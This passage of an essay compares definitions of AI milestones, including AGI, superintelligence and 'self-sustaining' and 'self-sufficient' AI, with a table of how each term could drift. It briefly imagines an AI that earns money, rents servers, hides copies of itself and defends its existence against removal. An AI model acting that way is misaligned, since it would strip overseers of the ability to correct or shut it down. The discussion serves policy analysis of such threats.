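As a threshold, though, SAI has most of the problems of AGI. To "exceed humans at any task humans can do", a machine must be able to learn to beat the best person at each task, which is the composite human standard plus a margin. Goldfeder and colleagues are open about wanting something superhuman, but this means we can't use SAI to tell when a machine has reached human level. Which tasks SAI covers beyond those humans can do depends on "utility", which they deliberately leave undefined, so a company could call a task useless because its system can't learn it.

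Speed doesn't provide a rule for combining results across tasks either. Suppose one system learns 95 of 100 new tasks in an hour each and never learns the other five, while another takes a week over each task but learns them all. The first has a much shorter median time, but only the second can adapt to every task, as the definition requires. Testers would also have to choose the tasks, and the list of things people can do keeps growing. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same objection to definitions based on performance.

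### Naming the dangerous abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues keep the term AGI but separate it from other kinds of AI that a government might worry about. Their "pandemic AI" could engineer new pathogens, and their "cyberwarfare AI" could carry out complex attacks on infrastructure. "Self-sustaining AI" could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Recursive AI" could do all of AI research and produce much better AI without human help. "Replacement AI" could do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Hendrycks and colleagues list superintelligence separately, using Bostrom's definition.

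These terms allow officials to respond to each danger separately. A system that could design a pathogen would be an emergency even if it lacked long-term memory, and officials wouldn't have to debate whether it was generally intelligent before acting. The table compares these terms with AGI on the same questions.

| Term | Compared with | Coverage | What has to succeed | How it could drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
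| Pandemic AI, cyberwarfare AI | Nobody | One kind of attack | One serious attack | Down, if people count systems that only give an expert some help |
| Fully automated research, recursive AI | Nobody, though researchers' current pace is an obvious baseline | All the work of building better AI | Every step | Down, if people drop "fully" |
| AI as adaptable as humans | "Humans", unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Either way, like AGI |
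| Replacement AI | Human workers, whom it must beat | Almost all tasks | "Almost all" | Either way, through the list of tasks |
| SAI | The best human at each task | Every human task, and other useful ones | Every task, with no time limit | Either way, through "utility" and the time allowed |
| Self-sustaining AI | Nobody | Running, getting resources, defending itself | All three | Down, if weak defences count |
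| Self-sufficient AI | Nobody | Everything it needs to keep going | Everything | Down, if it runs briefly or on stored supplies |
| Superintelligence | "Humans", far exceeded | Most or all domains | Unspecified | Down, as in Washington |

The most specific terms work best, but even they can be ambiguous. The Sanders–Casar press release says that today's models "can automate research". Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI's own help with research accounted for most of the acceleration. But people still do part of the research. "Automate" can mean doing some of a job or all of it, and only the second meaning matches Toner's milestone. A fairly direct test would be to have the human researchers stop work for six months and see whether progress continued at the same pace.

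Self-sustaining AI is a much weaker milestone than self-sufficient AI, despite the similar names. An AI that earned money online, rented its own servers and hid copies of itself might be self-sustaining in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense, but it would stop soon after people stopped running the power stations and making chips. Toner's self-sufficient AI would carry on without them. Computer worms have already survived for years by spreading to new machines and evading removal, so a definition of self-sustaining AI needs to specify what counts as defending itself, or a program with very little intelligence might meet it.

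Self-sufficiency is probably the hardest of these milestones to redefine, because physical requirements determine which tasks a system must perform, and it has to succeed at all of them. A system that can do everything except replace a worn-out part will eventually stop. Testers would only need to rule out a solar-powered computer that happens to run for ten years, for example by requiring the system to replace all its own chips at least once.

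But this reliability comes from a very high threshold. No single person can mine the materials for a computer chip, build the factory and generate the electricity, so the AI is being compared with a whole industrial economy, and much of the work is physical. An AI could match any individual at every mental task and still be decades from self-sufficiency if robots remained clumsy. It could also do terrible harm long before then with the help of people who didn't know what they were helping with. Hardly anyone could dispute that self-sufficient AI had arrived, but a government that waited for it before preparing would probably be too late.
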